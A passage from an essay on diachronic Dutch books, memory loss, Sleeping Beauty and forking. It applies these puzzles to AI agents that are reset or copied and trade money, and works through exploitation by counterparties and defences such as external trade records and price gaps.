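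The effect is smaller if replacement is less likely. If the guardians replace a sea traveler's memories with probability *q*, a traveler who remembers mountains should have credence ½ ÷ (½ + ½*q*) = 1/(1 + *q*) that she really saw them, which is about 0.91 when *q* = 0.1. The same calculation applies to an agent reading its own notes when an outsider might have rewritten them.

Some philosophers think the traveler should stay certain. In the talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether belief should depend only on present evidence or also on earlier evidence. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, argues from a variant of Shangri-La that an agent's evidence doesn't depend only on how the agent is now. On this view, a person can simply retain a fact about the past and reason from it without first inferring it from how things seem.

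This can't help a program set its prices, whatever its merits for people. Two copies with the same weights and the same context will quote the same price, or draw their quotes from the same distribution, even if the history in that context is genuine for one and forged for the other. If the copy with the genuine history has better evidence in Weatherson's sense, its prices can't reflect the difference.

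### Incoherence and self-doubt

The dinner is awkward for defenders of conditioning because a Dutch book argument seems to show that the diner is irrational. Anna Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch Books* uses a version in which the diner only suspects that she will forget. Suppose she puts the chance of forgetting at ½ and is certain that she is eating spaghetti. The counterparty charges her $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if she had spaghetti, and refunds the money unless she forgets. It also sells her a side bet for $0.45 that pays $0.90 if she forgets. If she forgets, it buys an identical spaghetti ticket from her for $0.10, her new price.

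| | Forgets, had spaghetti | Forgets, had something else | Remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on spaghetti, refunded unless she forgets | $0.00 | −$1.00 | $0.00 |
| Side bet on forgetting | +$0.45 | +$0.45 | −$0.45 |
| Later sale of a ticket on spaghetti | −$0.90 | +$0.10 | no trade |
| Total | −$0.45 | −$0.45 | −$0.45 |

Briggs accepts that this is a Dutch book but denies that it shows the diner is incoherent. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because there is no possible world in which both are true, but someone who believes *that she believes* both A and not-A may just be wrong about herself. Briggs calls this *self-doubt*, and it is often reasonable.

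The suppositional test applies this distinction to bets by checking what the bets the agent actually accepted would have paid in every possible world, including worlds where the agent would have had other credences and made other bets. The agent is incoherent if those bets lose in every world. Suppose the diner remembers her dinner, and so made only the two early bets. Those bets would have earned her 45 cents in a world where she had spaghetti and forgot it, so the book reveals only self-doubt. The Lewis and Teller bets against an agent that departs from conditioning do lose in every world, given Lewis's assumption that the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence.

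If the diner forgets, she makes all three bets, which together lose in every world. She counts as incoherent because she has failed to condition. Briggs allows that incoherence is sometimes unavoidable, or even worth choosing for the sake of something else, and that there is nothing wrong with expecting it in those cases. An agent that thinks its operator may reset it is in the diner's position.

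Briggs also gives a weaker principle, *Qualified Reflection*, which follows from the probability axioms and a few idealizing assumptions. An agent should match its present credence to its later one if it is certain that it will respond to any evidence by conditioning and that the evidence will be true. If it isn't certain of both, its present credence in a claim, given that its later credence will be *r*, should be *r* minus the amount by which it expects *r* to be too high. For the diner, *r* is 0.10, which is too low by 0.90, so the present credence should be 1. Briggs calls this rule *Distorted Reflection* and describes it as useful bookkeeping, much like Bayes's theorem.

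Mahtani objects that the suppositional test gives the wrong answer if the diner will also know her own later credence, perhaps because someone will offer her a bet on the spaghetti. Briggs's test considers only worlds where the agent's evidence is true. If the diner remembers and knows that her credence isn't 0.10, the test excludes the worlds where she forgot, and her two early bets lose 45 cents in every remaining world. The test then counts her as incoherent, although she has only gained some knowledge of herself. Briggs replied in correspondence that the diner does count as incoherent, since a coherent agent must be certain that it will condition and not merely do so by luck. Mahtani answers that it would be odd to call a chess spectator incoherent if she learns that one player can force checkmate in two moves and quickly works out which player it is, but isn't quite sure of her correct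 reasoning.

Mahtani seems right about the chess spectator. The objection is also stronger for software than for people, since an agent that quotes prices can usually read its own quotes. But the dispute is about whether the agent is at fault, and the diner loses 45 cents either way. If a software agent were in her place, its owner would lose the same amount.

### What the counterparty is allowed to know

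An opponent who has seen how a coin landed can always sell a losing bet on it, and the buyer is not irrational for accepting. Writing about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in 2004, Christopher Hitchcock therefore proposed that a Dutch book shows an agent is irrational only if the counterparty can carry it out without information that the agent lacks.

The condition works well for judging what a loss shows about the loser's rationality, but it doesn't stop anyone from exploiting an agent for money. When an operator resets an agent, the agent's customers still have their records of past trades with it, and those records are enough to exploit it without inside knowledge of the world. Sometimes customers can even cause the reset. If a trading agent keeps its memory only within one conversation, a customer can reset it by opening a new one.

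### A round trip across a reset

Suppose an operator saves an agent at a checkpoint where it has credence 0.5 in H, the claim that a shipment will arrive on time. The agent then reads a port report and conditions on it, moving to 0.9 if the news is good and 0.1 if it is bad. The agent must consider good and bad news equally likely, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The counterparty trades one $1 ticket on H with the agent at the agent's new price. The operator then restores the checkpoint, and the counterparty reverses the trade at 50 cents.

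| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reset | Agent buys a ticket for $0.90 | Agent sells a ticket for $0.10 |
| After the reset | Agent sells a ticket for $0.50 | Agent buys a ticket for $0.50 |
| Result, whether or not H is true | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |

The tickets cancel, so the agent loses 40 cents whether or not the shipment arrives, even though it obeyed the probability axioms throughout and conditioned correctly on the report. If the agent can read the report again after each reset, the counterparty can repeat the trades, and a $10 account would be empty after 25 rounds.

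The loss comes from the trade after the reset. After good news the ticket is worth 90 cents by the agent's informed credence, so paying 90 cents is fair and accepting 50 gives away 40. If the agent foresaw this and declined to trade before the reset, its restored self would still sell at 50 cents, and the owner would lose 40 cents on average instead of for certain.

Rescorla defended agents that violate reflection by pointing out that a counterparty may misread their credences. That defense helps little here, because the counterparty needs to know only what prices the agent accepted, not what it believes.

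If the counterparty forgot as well, the sure loss would disappear. Suppose it loses its records in the reset and always offers to buy one ticket for 50 cents. After good news the agent loses 40 cents as before. After bad news it has sold two tickets, for 10 cents and 50, on a claim with a 10% chance of being true, which leaves it 40 cents ahead on average (0.60 − 2 × 0.10). The two cases cancel in expectation by the checkpoint credences. More generally, there is no sure loss as long as neither the reset nor the later offers depend on what the agent learned. The proof that conditioning protects an agent then still applies, because every bet the restored agent accepts also has an expected value of at least zero by the checkpoint credences. So Hitchcock's condition determines whether an agent that conditions faces a sure loss, since the round trip guarantees one only because the counterparty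 remembers which way the agent traded.

A different credence after the reset would not reduce the agent's average loss. Suppose the restored agent trades at some other price *x* between 10 and 90 cents. It loses 0.90 − *x* after good news and *x* − 0.10 after bad news. The two losses add up to 80 cents whatever *x* is, so the average stays at 40 cents. At *x* = 0.90, the agent loses nothing after good news and 80 cents after bad news, so it no longer loses for sure, but its average loss is the same. Shangri-La is the extreme case, where the credences are 1 or 0 on the road and ½ in the city, and the average loss is 50 cents.

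### Defences against the round trip

The most direct defence is a record of the agent's holdings, kept outside the agent so that a reset doesn't erase it. Using the record only to limit the agent's total exposure would not stop the damaging trade, because selling a ticket that the agent already holds reduces exposure. But the agent can also use the record to infer what it used to know, because it knows how it sets its prices. If the record shows that it bought a ticket for 90 cents, it can infer that it had good news and return to a credence of 0.9, even though it doesn't remember the news. The LessWrong post *person moments make sense of anthropics* makes the general point that a past self's credences are just another source of information, and one can update on them as usual.

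This defence is only as reliable as the record. Suppose one record in ten is wrong, showing a purchase where there was a sale or the reverse. An agent whose record shows a purchase at 90 cents should then have credence 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in H. A counterparty who remembers the real trade makes 8 cents when the record is right and 72 cents when it is wrong, so the agent is still sure to lose at least 8 cents. An agent that can edit its own trading record, or be talked into editing it, has a weaker defence than one that cannot.

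An agent without a record can treat the offer as evidence. Suppose a trader offers to buy a ticket from an agent that knows it was just reset. The agent assigns probability *w* to the trader remembering its last trade, and otherwise assumes the trader is an ordinary customer, equally likely to buy or sell. A trader who remembers would be buying only if the forgotten news was good. The offer therefore raises the probability of good news from ½ to (1 + *w*)/2, and the credence in H from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4*w*. At *w* = 0.25, the agent should ask for 60 cents to sell and, by the same reasoning, pay no more than 40 cents to buy.

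The agent still loses 30 cents to a trader who remembers. It earns this back from the ordinary customers, who are three times as common and each pay it 10 cents more than the ticket is worth on average. So the agent breaks even if it has estimated *w* correctly, but its ordinary customers cover the loss caused by its poor memory. The sure loss vanishes only at *w* = 1, when the agent is certain that it faces someone who remembers.

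A fixed gap between buying and selling prices needs no such estimate. If the agent always buys for 20 cents less than its credence and sells for 20 cents more, it pays 70 cents for the ticket after good news and sells it for 70 after the reset. To prevent a loss, the gap must be at least as large as the change in credence that the reset undoes. In this case the gap is 40 cents on a $1 ticket, which would drive away most ordinary business. The precaution is reasonable for small pieces of news, since a 5-cent gap covers any report that moves the agent's credence by five percentage points or less.

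The operator can also stop the agent from trading after a restore. The surrounding software has to enforce this ban, because the agent may not know it was restored. The ban should last until the ticket settles or the agent has recovered the information it lost, and it should cover every copy started from the checkpoint. Otherwise the counterparty can make the same trade with a fresh copy, which also has credence 0.5. During the ban, the agent can't get out of positions it already holds. If customers can trigger restarts, any of them could use the ban to keep the agent out of the market.

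A reliable record is the best of these defences where the operator can provide one, because it restores the missing information. The others only limit what the counterparty can do with the advantage.

### Restarting a seller to get a better price

A buyer can also gain from resets without any change in the seller's information. Suppose an AI seller's opening quotes for a laptop are spread evenly at random between $80 and $120, and the buyer can accept any of them. A buyer who asks once pays $100 on average, but one who restarts the conversation can collect several independent quotes and take the lowest, which for *n* quotes averages 80 + 40/(*n* + 1) dollars. That average is $88 for four quotes and $84 for nine. Each restart lowers it by less than the one before, but if restarts are free, the buyer may as well continue until the price is close to $80.

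If the laptop cost $70, the seller's average profit falls from $30 to $18, but it still makes money on every sale. In the terms of the first section, this is a forgone gain rather than a sure loss. If the laptop cost $85, one quote in eight would be below cost, and the lowest of four would be below cost 41% of the time. The seller would then be more likely to lose money on a sale, but not certain to.

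If the agent would also buy laptops at whatever price it quotes, the counterparty could collect four quotes, buy at the lowest and sell back at the highest. The gap averages $24, and the counterparty can see it before committing to anything, so the agent is certain to lose money whenever two quotes differ. A seller can prevent both problems by fixing its quote for each product and day, so that a restart produces the same quote. A firm minimum price limits the losses from restarts but doesn't prevent them.

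Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a buyer restarts an AI seller, or questions many copies of it, and keeps the best price. The closest work is *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an online marketplace where AI models run shops for a year and bargain with suppliers. The models could keep notes of what they had paid, but over 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of pushing the price down as the year went on.

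That result is weak evidence about AI sellers, because fixed rules set the supplier's prices and a language model only put them into words. A buyer who restarts the seller needs random variation to choose from, and there was none. Fan and colleagues chose this design because suppliers played by language models, as in the earlier Vending-Bench tests, respond very unpredictably and are open to manipulation.

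In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained over the price of a car and nine other terms of the sale, such as delivery and warranty. The final agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than the agents' priorities. If a seller's opening price varies between conversations, a buyer who restarts until it gets a low one might keep much of that advantage in the final deal. The experiment didn't test this, because it varied only what each side knew about the other and didn't let either side restart. It included 100 negotiations per condition, but each used new random preferences, so the spread of prices doesn't show how much a single seller's quotes would vary.

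## Uncertainty about which copy one is

The standard puzzle about self-location is the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, which Adam Elga made widely known in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but she cannot tell the wakings apart. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

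The operator of a software agent would run it from a checkpoint on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, restore the checkpoint and run it again on Tuesday.

### Three answers

A *thirder* answers 1/3. Elga argues for this answer by first supposing that Beauty learns it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, and could even toss it on Monday night, so she should then consider heads and tails equally likely. If she instead learns that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday. The three possible wakings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails) are therefore equally likely, and only one of them follows heads. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports that most published work on the problem defends the thirder answer.

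David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and that she has learned nothing relevant since, because she knew she would wake up. *Lewis's halfer* therefore gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails wakings. Conditioning on the remaining 1/2 and 1/4 raises her credence in heads to 2/3, which is odd because the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet.

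A *double halfer* still assigns heads a probability of 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. One version of the view follows the Halfer Rule, described in Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). Under this rule, an agent discards the possible histories of the world that the evidence excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The two possible histories here, one with heads and one with tails, both include a Monday waking, so learning that it is Monday excludes neither.

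| | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The double halfer avoids the odd 2/3, but Michael Titelbaum found a similar oddity in 2012. Suppose the researchers toss a second fair coin on Tuesday that affects nothing, and Beauty estimates the probability that *today's* coin lands heads. If the first coin lands heads, today is Monday and today's coin is that first coin, which contributes 1/2. If it lands tails and today is Tuesday, which has credence 1/4 if she splits tails evenly between the two days, the second coin has an even chance of heads, which contributes 1/8. The double halfer's total is 5/8, while a thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Joel Pust accepts Titelbaum's result but denies that it is a special problem for halfers. Ackermans (2025) replies in *A double-halfer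 embarrassment* that thirders face no such embarrassment, whereas double halfers must treat Beauty's evidence differently for Monday's coin and for today's.

### The same problem with a fork

*Belief update across fission* (Schwarz, 2015) replaces the second waking with a second person. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and rebuilds it on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine also builds a second body on Tuesday. In the software equivalent, an operator starts one copy of an agent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

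As with Beauty, there is one waking after heads and two after tails, but nobody in Fred's case forgets anything, since each successor remembers all of Fred's life. On waking, Beauty can rule out that it is the Tuesday after heads, because she would then be asleep. Fred's successors have no such possibility to rule out, because no Fred exists on the Tuesday after heads. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025), Schwarz accepts that Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3 but suggests that Fred's supports it to degree 1/2.

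Forking and resetting also seem to call for different updates afterwards. Suppose that after tails, the operator deletes the first copy the following night and keeps the second. A copy that gave ½ to heads and ¼ to being each of the two tails copies, and then finds itself still running, can rule out being the deleted one, so its credence in heads rises to 2/3. Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, thinks this is right for Fred, who is forked, but not for Beauty, who is reset. When she wakes on Wednesday with the experiment over, her survival isn't news to her, and 1/2 seems the right credence in heads. An agent that can't tell whether its operator resets it or forks it may therefore not know which update rule applies.

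### Hitchcock's bets against halfers

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, offers Beauty a bet on tails on Sunday and a bet on heads each time she wakes. Every bet is fair if her credence in heads is 1/2.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: bet on tails, costs $15, pays $30 | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday: bet on heads, costs $10, pays $20 | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday: bet on heads, same terms | no waking | −$10 |
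| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A thirder values the heads ticket at $6.67 and refuses to pay $10 for it. A halfer of either kind accepts, provided she values each bet by what that bet alone brings in. (Some halfers escape by following EDT, although Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a variant in which EDT agents lose too.)

Hitchcock's counterparty needs no knowledge that Beauty lacks. It goes to sleep when she does, takes the same drug, and makes the same offer whenever the two of them wake. The scheme is even easier to use against forked copies, because a standing offer to every running copy has the same effect and the counterparty doesn't have to know how many copies there are. If the copies share an account, the account loses $5.

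Some halfers answer that Beauty can believe the probability of heads is 1/2 and still bet as if it were 1/3, because she places the bet twice if the coin lands tails. *Bayesian Beauty* describes it as often accepted that halfers should not bet at the odds that match their beliefs. A counterparty exploits an agent through the odds it accepts, whatever it believes, so the practical advice for a developer is the same as the thirder's, which is to have the agent bet as if the probability of heads were 1/3.

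Bets of this kind can't guarantee a thirder a loss. Suppose the bet at each waking gains her *h* dollars after heads and *t* after tails, either of which can be negative. She accepts it only if *h* + 2*t* is at least zero. She accepts a Sunday bet that gains *H* after heads and *T* after tails only if *H* + *T* is at least zero. Adding these gives (*H* + *h*) + (*T* + 2*t*) ≥ 0. The brackets are her overall results after heads and after tails, so they can't both be losses. If tails led to nine copies instead of two wakings, the same reasoning would make 1/10 the safe price for a ticket on heads.

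### The apparent book against thirders

The thirder's safety from exploitation is surprising, because her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 without any news, and Lewis and Teller showed how to exploit an agent that departs from conditioning. Schwarz describes the obvious way to try to exploit her. On Sunday she accepts a deal that gains $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. On Monday she accepts another that loses $9 on heads and gains $6 on tails, which has an expected value of $1 at her new credence. Together, the two deals lose her $1 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

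But the counterparty must make the second offer only on Monday. If it made the offer at both wakings, Beauty would end up $5 ahead if the coin landed tails. The scheme therefore requires someone to know what day it is, which violates Hitchcock's condition that a fair counterparty uses no information the agent lacks. If Beauty knew about the scheme, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday. Her credence in heads would then become 1/2, and she would refuse.

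As with resets, Hitchcock's condition doesn't protect a software agent from customers who know more than it does, for example because they can see session numbers missing from its context.

Schwarz also has a version that doesn't require anyone to know the day. Beauty can say "deal" at any waking. After heads, saying it costs her $9. After tails, she gains a single $6 if she says it on both days and nothing otherwise. If she is a thirder, she values saying "deal" at −3 + 4*p* dollars, where *p* is her credence that, after tails, she says it at the other waking too. So she says it whenever *p* is above 3/4, and she may well be that confident, since both wakings start from the same state. With the Sunday deal added, she is again sure to lose $1. The proof in the last section doesn't cover this version because it assumed that every waking's bet settles separately.

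### The Monday bet against Lewis's halfer

Kai Draper and Joel Pust had doubts about Hitchcock's argument and wanted a Dutch book that avoided them. *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty* (Draper and Pust, 2008) gives one that, as Conitzer explains, uses the jump to 2/3 in the credence that Lewis's halfer gives to heads. On Sunday the counterparty buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. On Monday, after the researchers tell her what day it is, it sells her an identical ticket for 67 cents. She loses 17 cents however the coin lands.

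This Dutch book has one bet on Sunday and one on Monday, whether the coin lands heads or tails, so nobody can object that tails doubled the stake. Both sides know it is Monday when they make the second bet. The double halfer and the thirder are not affected, because both have credence 1/2 in heads once they know it is Monday. The double halfer is still vulnerable to Hitchcock's bets, and Lewis's halfer is vulnerable to both sets of bets. One issue in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Simple Dutch books versus Sleeping Beauty halfers* is whether Monday's Beauty is betting for the benefit of the Beauty who collects on Wednesday. Copies of an AI agent that draw on one owner's account usually do bet for the benefit of the copy that collects.

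### Agents that do not know the time

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018), the puzzle arises instead because the coin gives probabilities for *runs*, while an agent that wakes up needs probabilities for the *points* it might be at. A run is one complete history of a system, and a point is a moment in a run. There are two natural ways to get probabilities for points. One divides each run's probability among the points in it that the agent can't tell apart. The other gives each of those points the run's full probability, then scales everything so the total is 1. If heads has probability *b*, an awakened Beauty's credence in heads is *b* under the first method and *b*/(2 − *b*) under the second. For a fair coin, these are 1/2 and 1/3.

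The two methods disagree only when some runs contain more indistinguishable points than others. Perfect memory doesn't prevent this, but always knowing the time does, because the agent then considers at most one point in each run possible. In Halpern's example, an agent forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing. The experiment ends after one round if the coin landed heads and after two if it landed tails, and the agent is told when it ends. Until then, the agent faces the same question as Beauty.

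Halpern proves that if an agent has perfect recall, the dividing method changes its credences about runs by conditioning. The method also satisfies a weak form of reflection, in which the present credence lies between the lowest and highest credences the agent might have at a given later time. Neither result holds for the second method, since Beauty's credence in heads goes from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens. In Halpern's example, a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and tails leads to 9,900 wakings. By the second method, an agent that was almost certain of heads on Sunday becomes 99% sure of tails as soon as it wakes.

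He doesn't think bets can settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether they pay at every waking or once per run. He gives his own book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. At each waking she can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, but the researchers charge her and pay her only once per run. She loses $5 either way. However, the book works only if she judges the second ticket by its stated terms. If she expects to accept at the other waking, accepting now gains her nothing after tails and costs her $20 after heads.

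A reliable clock in the context would remove this uncertainty for Halpern's agents, but not for two forked copies running at the same time, which would need an identifier instead.

### Passing beliefs on to copies

Schwarz (2015) imagines designing intelligent amoebae that regularly split in two, and asks what rule they should use to pass on their beliefs. He proposes first moving the credence in each possible situation to the situation that will follow it, dividing the credence if several will follow. The new copy then conditions on whatever it observes. Fred starts with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. The tails half splits into 1/4 for each moon, and if a successor learns that he is on Monday, his credence in heads rises to 2/3. These credences match those of Lewis's halfer.

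The credence is divided among the copies because otherwise the number of copies would count as evidence. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its operator doubles the number of copies every night or never forks it. If each copy inherited the full credence, the agent's credence in nightly forking would rise to 2/3 after one night and over 99.9% after ten, even though it had observed nothing relevant.

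Schwarz proves that his rule is safe from a Dutch book if we add up the bets along a single line of descent. If we add up every copy's bets, the rule can lead to a sure loss. Suppose Fred accepts a deal on Sunday that gains $10 on tails and loses $9 on heads, and each successor then accepts one that gains $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. The total is −$1 after heads, when there is one successor, and −$4 after tails, when there are two. Schwarz answers, much as Christensen did, that three strangers could sensibly make the same bets and lose money as a group. As before, this defends Fred but not an owner whose copies share an account.

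In a 2025 paper, Schwarz treats Sleeping Beauty as an agent in danger of losing information. He asks which update she should plan on Sunday if she wants her later credences to be as accurate as possible. If the coin lands tails, she will hold the same credence at two wakings. The best credence in heads is 1/3 if we add up the accuracy of the two wakings and 1/2 if we average it. Schwarz prefers the average, because with the total an agent could improve its score just by having more copies. He accepts that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3 but concludes that she should believe 1/2. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, also from 2025, he argues more generally that rational belief can differ from what present evidence supports. He concedes that a counterparty can exploit Beauty, but takes this to show only that her circumstances are not ideal.

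Ackermans (2026) objects that the averaging rule's answer depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory. The rule gives 1/2 if they erase Monday's memory only after tails, 1/3 if they erase it whichever way the coin lands, and 3/7 if they also erase Tuesday's memory after tails. The answers differ because the rule averages over every later moment at which Sunday's plan takes effect, which can include Wednesday. Those details shouldn't matter to Beauty on Monday. Ackermans suggests averaging only over moments that she can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions.

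But even the repaired rule gives a different answer if Beauty has a lucid dream each morning before the researchers might wake her. In the dream, it could be either day and the coin could have landed either way, so Ackermans assigns each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Waking up rules out heads on Tuesday, so the probability of heads becomes 1/3. In the software version, which is an ordinary design, the operator starts the agent from the checkpoint on both days but sends it a task on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. An agent that waits for its task before betting would then have reason to bet as if the probability of heads were 1/3.

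### When irrelevant details change the price

The Halfer Rule has a more serious problem with irrelevant details. In Titelbaum's *Technicolor Beauty*, the researchers show Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, and a fair die decides the order. Before the experiment, the probability was 1/4 for heads with red on Monday, 1/4 for heads with blue on Monday, and 1/2 for tails, when she would see both colors. If she wakes and sees red, she can exclude only heads with blue. That leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Blue would have the same effect, so a double halfer who follows this rule gives the thirder's answer whichever color she sees.

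Other details have a similar effect. If each waking has an independent chance *d* of including some detail, such as a fly on the wall, then noticing it changes Beauty's credence in heads to 1/(3 − *d*), which is very close to 1/3 when the detail is rare. The forum post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* recommends an analysis by the statistician Radford Neal that includes everything Beauty observes. Real wakings are full of rare details, so on this analysis her credence ends up close to 1/3. A software agent could be an exception, because its operator can give two runs exactly the same input.

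Conitzer's example makes the problem worse. The researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days, showing her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart. If she sees heads, the probability that the two coins match should be 1/2, since one fair coin gives no information about the other. But the Halfer Rule excludes only the case of two tails, and the coins match in one of the three cases left, so it gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails.

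There are always two wakings, so a counterparty can exploit this without any dispute about their number. On Sunday it sells her two $1 tickets on a match for 50 cents each, and at each waking it buys one back for 33 cents. She loses about 33 cents in all. If the researchers also tell her the day a little later, her credence returns to 1/2, so the counterparty could buy a ticket for 33 cents and sell it back for 50 within a single waking. Thirders have credence 1/2 throughout and lose nothing.

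Lewis's halfer can avoid this by treating her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings. She then gets 1/2 in the two-coin case, and Schwarz's 2025 rule likewise keeps her at 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty. But if the researchers save money by waking her only on days when the coin shows heads, the random-draw method gives 1/3 for a match, so her price depends on whether they would have woken her on a tails day. John Pittard showed that this approach can also lead two people with the same information to different credences, and Conitzer points out that a third party could profit by trading between them.

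### Bets sized for growth

All these arguments assume that an agent accepts any bet with a positive expected value. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) rejects that assumption. If Beauty could stake any share of her wealth at even odds, she would maximize expected value by staking all of it on tails every time, which would ruin her the first time the coin landed heads. The paper instead supposes that the experiment repeats many times, that she carries her wealth from one run to the next, and that she sizes her bets by the *Kelly criterion*, a standard rule that maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. If she stakes a share *b* on tails at each waking, one run with heads and one with tails together multiply her wealth by (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)². The best share is one third, whether she calculates it on Sunday with credence 1/2 in heads or on waking with credence 1/3.

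Abramowitz then lets a counterparty set the bets, which Beauty can accept or refuse. He assumes that every bet is a share of her current wealth, that she doesn't know how much she has, and that the counterparty fixes its offers in advance and makes the same one at every waking. Under these conditions, nobody can make a Dutch book against a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate. The proof is the earlier one with multiplication in place of addition. A halfer can still lose money however the coin lands. For example, she would accept a Sunday bet that doubles her money on tails and loses 35% of it on heads. She would then accept waking bets that gain 50% on heads and lose 33% on tails. If she starts with $100, she ends with $97.50 after heads and about $89.80 after tails.

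Abramowitz presents this as a correction to Hitchcock, whose bets he thinks a rational Beauty would refuse. But his objection is weak when the stakes are small. A growth-maximizing halfer with $10,000 would accept all of Hitchcock's bets if the winnings on each were 5 cents higher, and she would still be sure to lose $4.95.

The proof also assumes that the wakings come one after another, so that the second bet stakes a share of what the first one left. Forked copies that bet at the same time stake shares of the same balance, so two gains of 40% add up to 80% instead of compounding to 96%. This difference can cause a sure loss for a thirder who follows Abramowitz's rule. Suppose the Sunday bet gains 90% on heads and loses 47% on tails, and the later bet loses 48.5% on heads and gains 40% on tails. Both pass the thirder's test, since 1.9 × 0.53 and 0.515 × 1.4² are each slightly more than 1.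 With two wakings in sequence, $100 becomes about $104 after tails, so there is no sure loss. With two copies betting at once, it becomes $95.40 after tails and $97.85 after heads, so the thirder loses either way. A copy that knew the other was betting at the same time would use 1.8 in place of 1.4² and refuse the bet.

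## Whether a choice counts for one copy or for all

Hitchcock's bets exploit a halfer who values each bet by its own payoff alone. Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that a halfer who follows EDT doesn't value them that way. At each waking, the counterparty offers Beauty a ticket on heads that costs $10 and pays $20. If the coin landed tails, she gets this offer twice in the same state of mind, so buying the ticket now is a sure sign that she also buys it at the other waking. If she buys, an EDT halfer expects to gain $10 after heads and lose $20 after tails. With credence 1/2 in each, her expected loss is $5, so she refuses.

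A CDT halfer has the same credence, but she treats her choice at the other waking as fixed, so she still considers the ticket fair and suffers the sure loss.

The EDT halfer's credence in heads is 1/2, but she would pay at most $6.67 for the heads ticket, the same as the thirder. *Bayesian Beauty* points out that such cases cast doubt on the usual practice of inferring an agent's credences from its betting odds. From here on, we have to distinguish credences from prices.

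In 2006, Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb defended halfers by comparing Beauty's bet to an even-money bet on heads that uses real money if the coin landed tails and counterfeit money if it landed heads. If you know this, you should refuse the bet even with credence 1/2 in heads, because only the losses are real. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply in *The Puzzle of the Hats* (2010) that Beauty's offer is real however the coin landed. Only the number of offers depends on the coin, and that number affects the value of her present choice only if she follows EDT. So a halfer who wants to refuse Hitchcock's ticket seems to need EDT.

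### Briggs's proof

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proves that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are safe from Dutch books. The halfers in the proof follow the Halfer Rule, so they are double halfers.

Suppose an agent wakes N times in a possible world W and gains X there each time it accepts a bet (X is negative for a loss). Let P(W) be its credence in W before it considers which waking this is. A CDT thirder's credence in W is proportional to P(W) × N, and it counts the gain there as X. An EDT halfer's credence in W is P(W), and it counts the gain as N × X because it expects to accept every time. Both therefore accept a bet only if the sum of P(W) × N × X over all possible worlds is at least zero.

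N × X is the bet's total payoff if W is the actual world. An agent that uses this test therefore accepts only bets whose expected total, judged from outside the experiment, is at least zero. To complete the proof, Briggs imagines an ordinary agent that bets once in each world and updates by conditioning. For every bet that Beauty accepts, the ordinary agent would accept a corresponding bet with the payoff multiplied by the expected number of wakings. If Beauty's bets added up to a sure loss, the ordinary agent's would too, but Teller had already shown that the ordinary agent's bets cannot do so.

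The table shows the most each kind of agent would pay for a $1 ticket on tails that is offered at every waking.

| | Credence in tails | Times it counts the result after tails | Weight of tails to heads | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | Once | 1 to 1 | $0.50 |
| CDT thirder | 2/3 | Once | 2 to 1 | $0.67 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 | Twice | 2 to 1 | $0.67 |
| EDT thirder | 2/3 | Twice | 4 to 1 | $0.80 |

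Briggs assumes that the agent is certain to bet the same way at all the wakings it can't tell apart, that accepting a bet is no evidence about the claim it is betting on, and that accepting has no effects apart from the stated payoff. The agent must also be right about which bets it will get. Hitchcock put this last condition in terms of what the counterparty knows, but Briggs points out that a counterparty could mislead an agent without meaning to.

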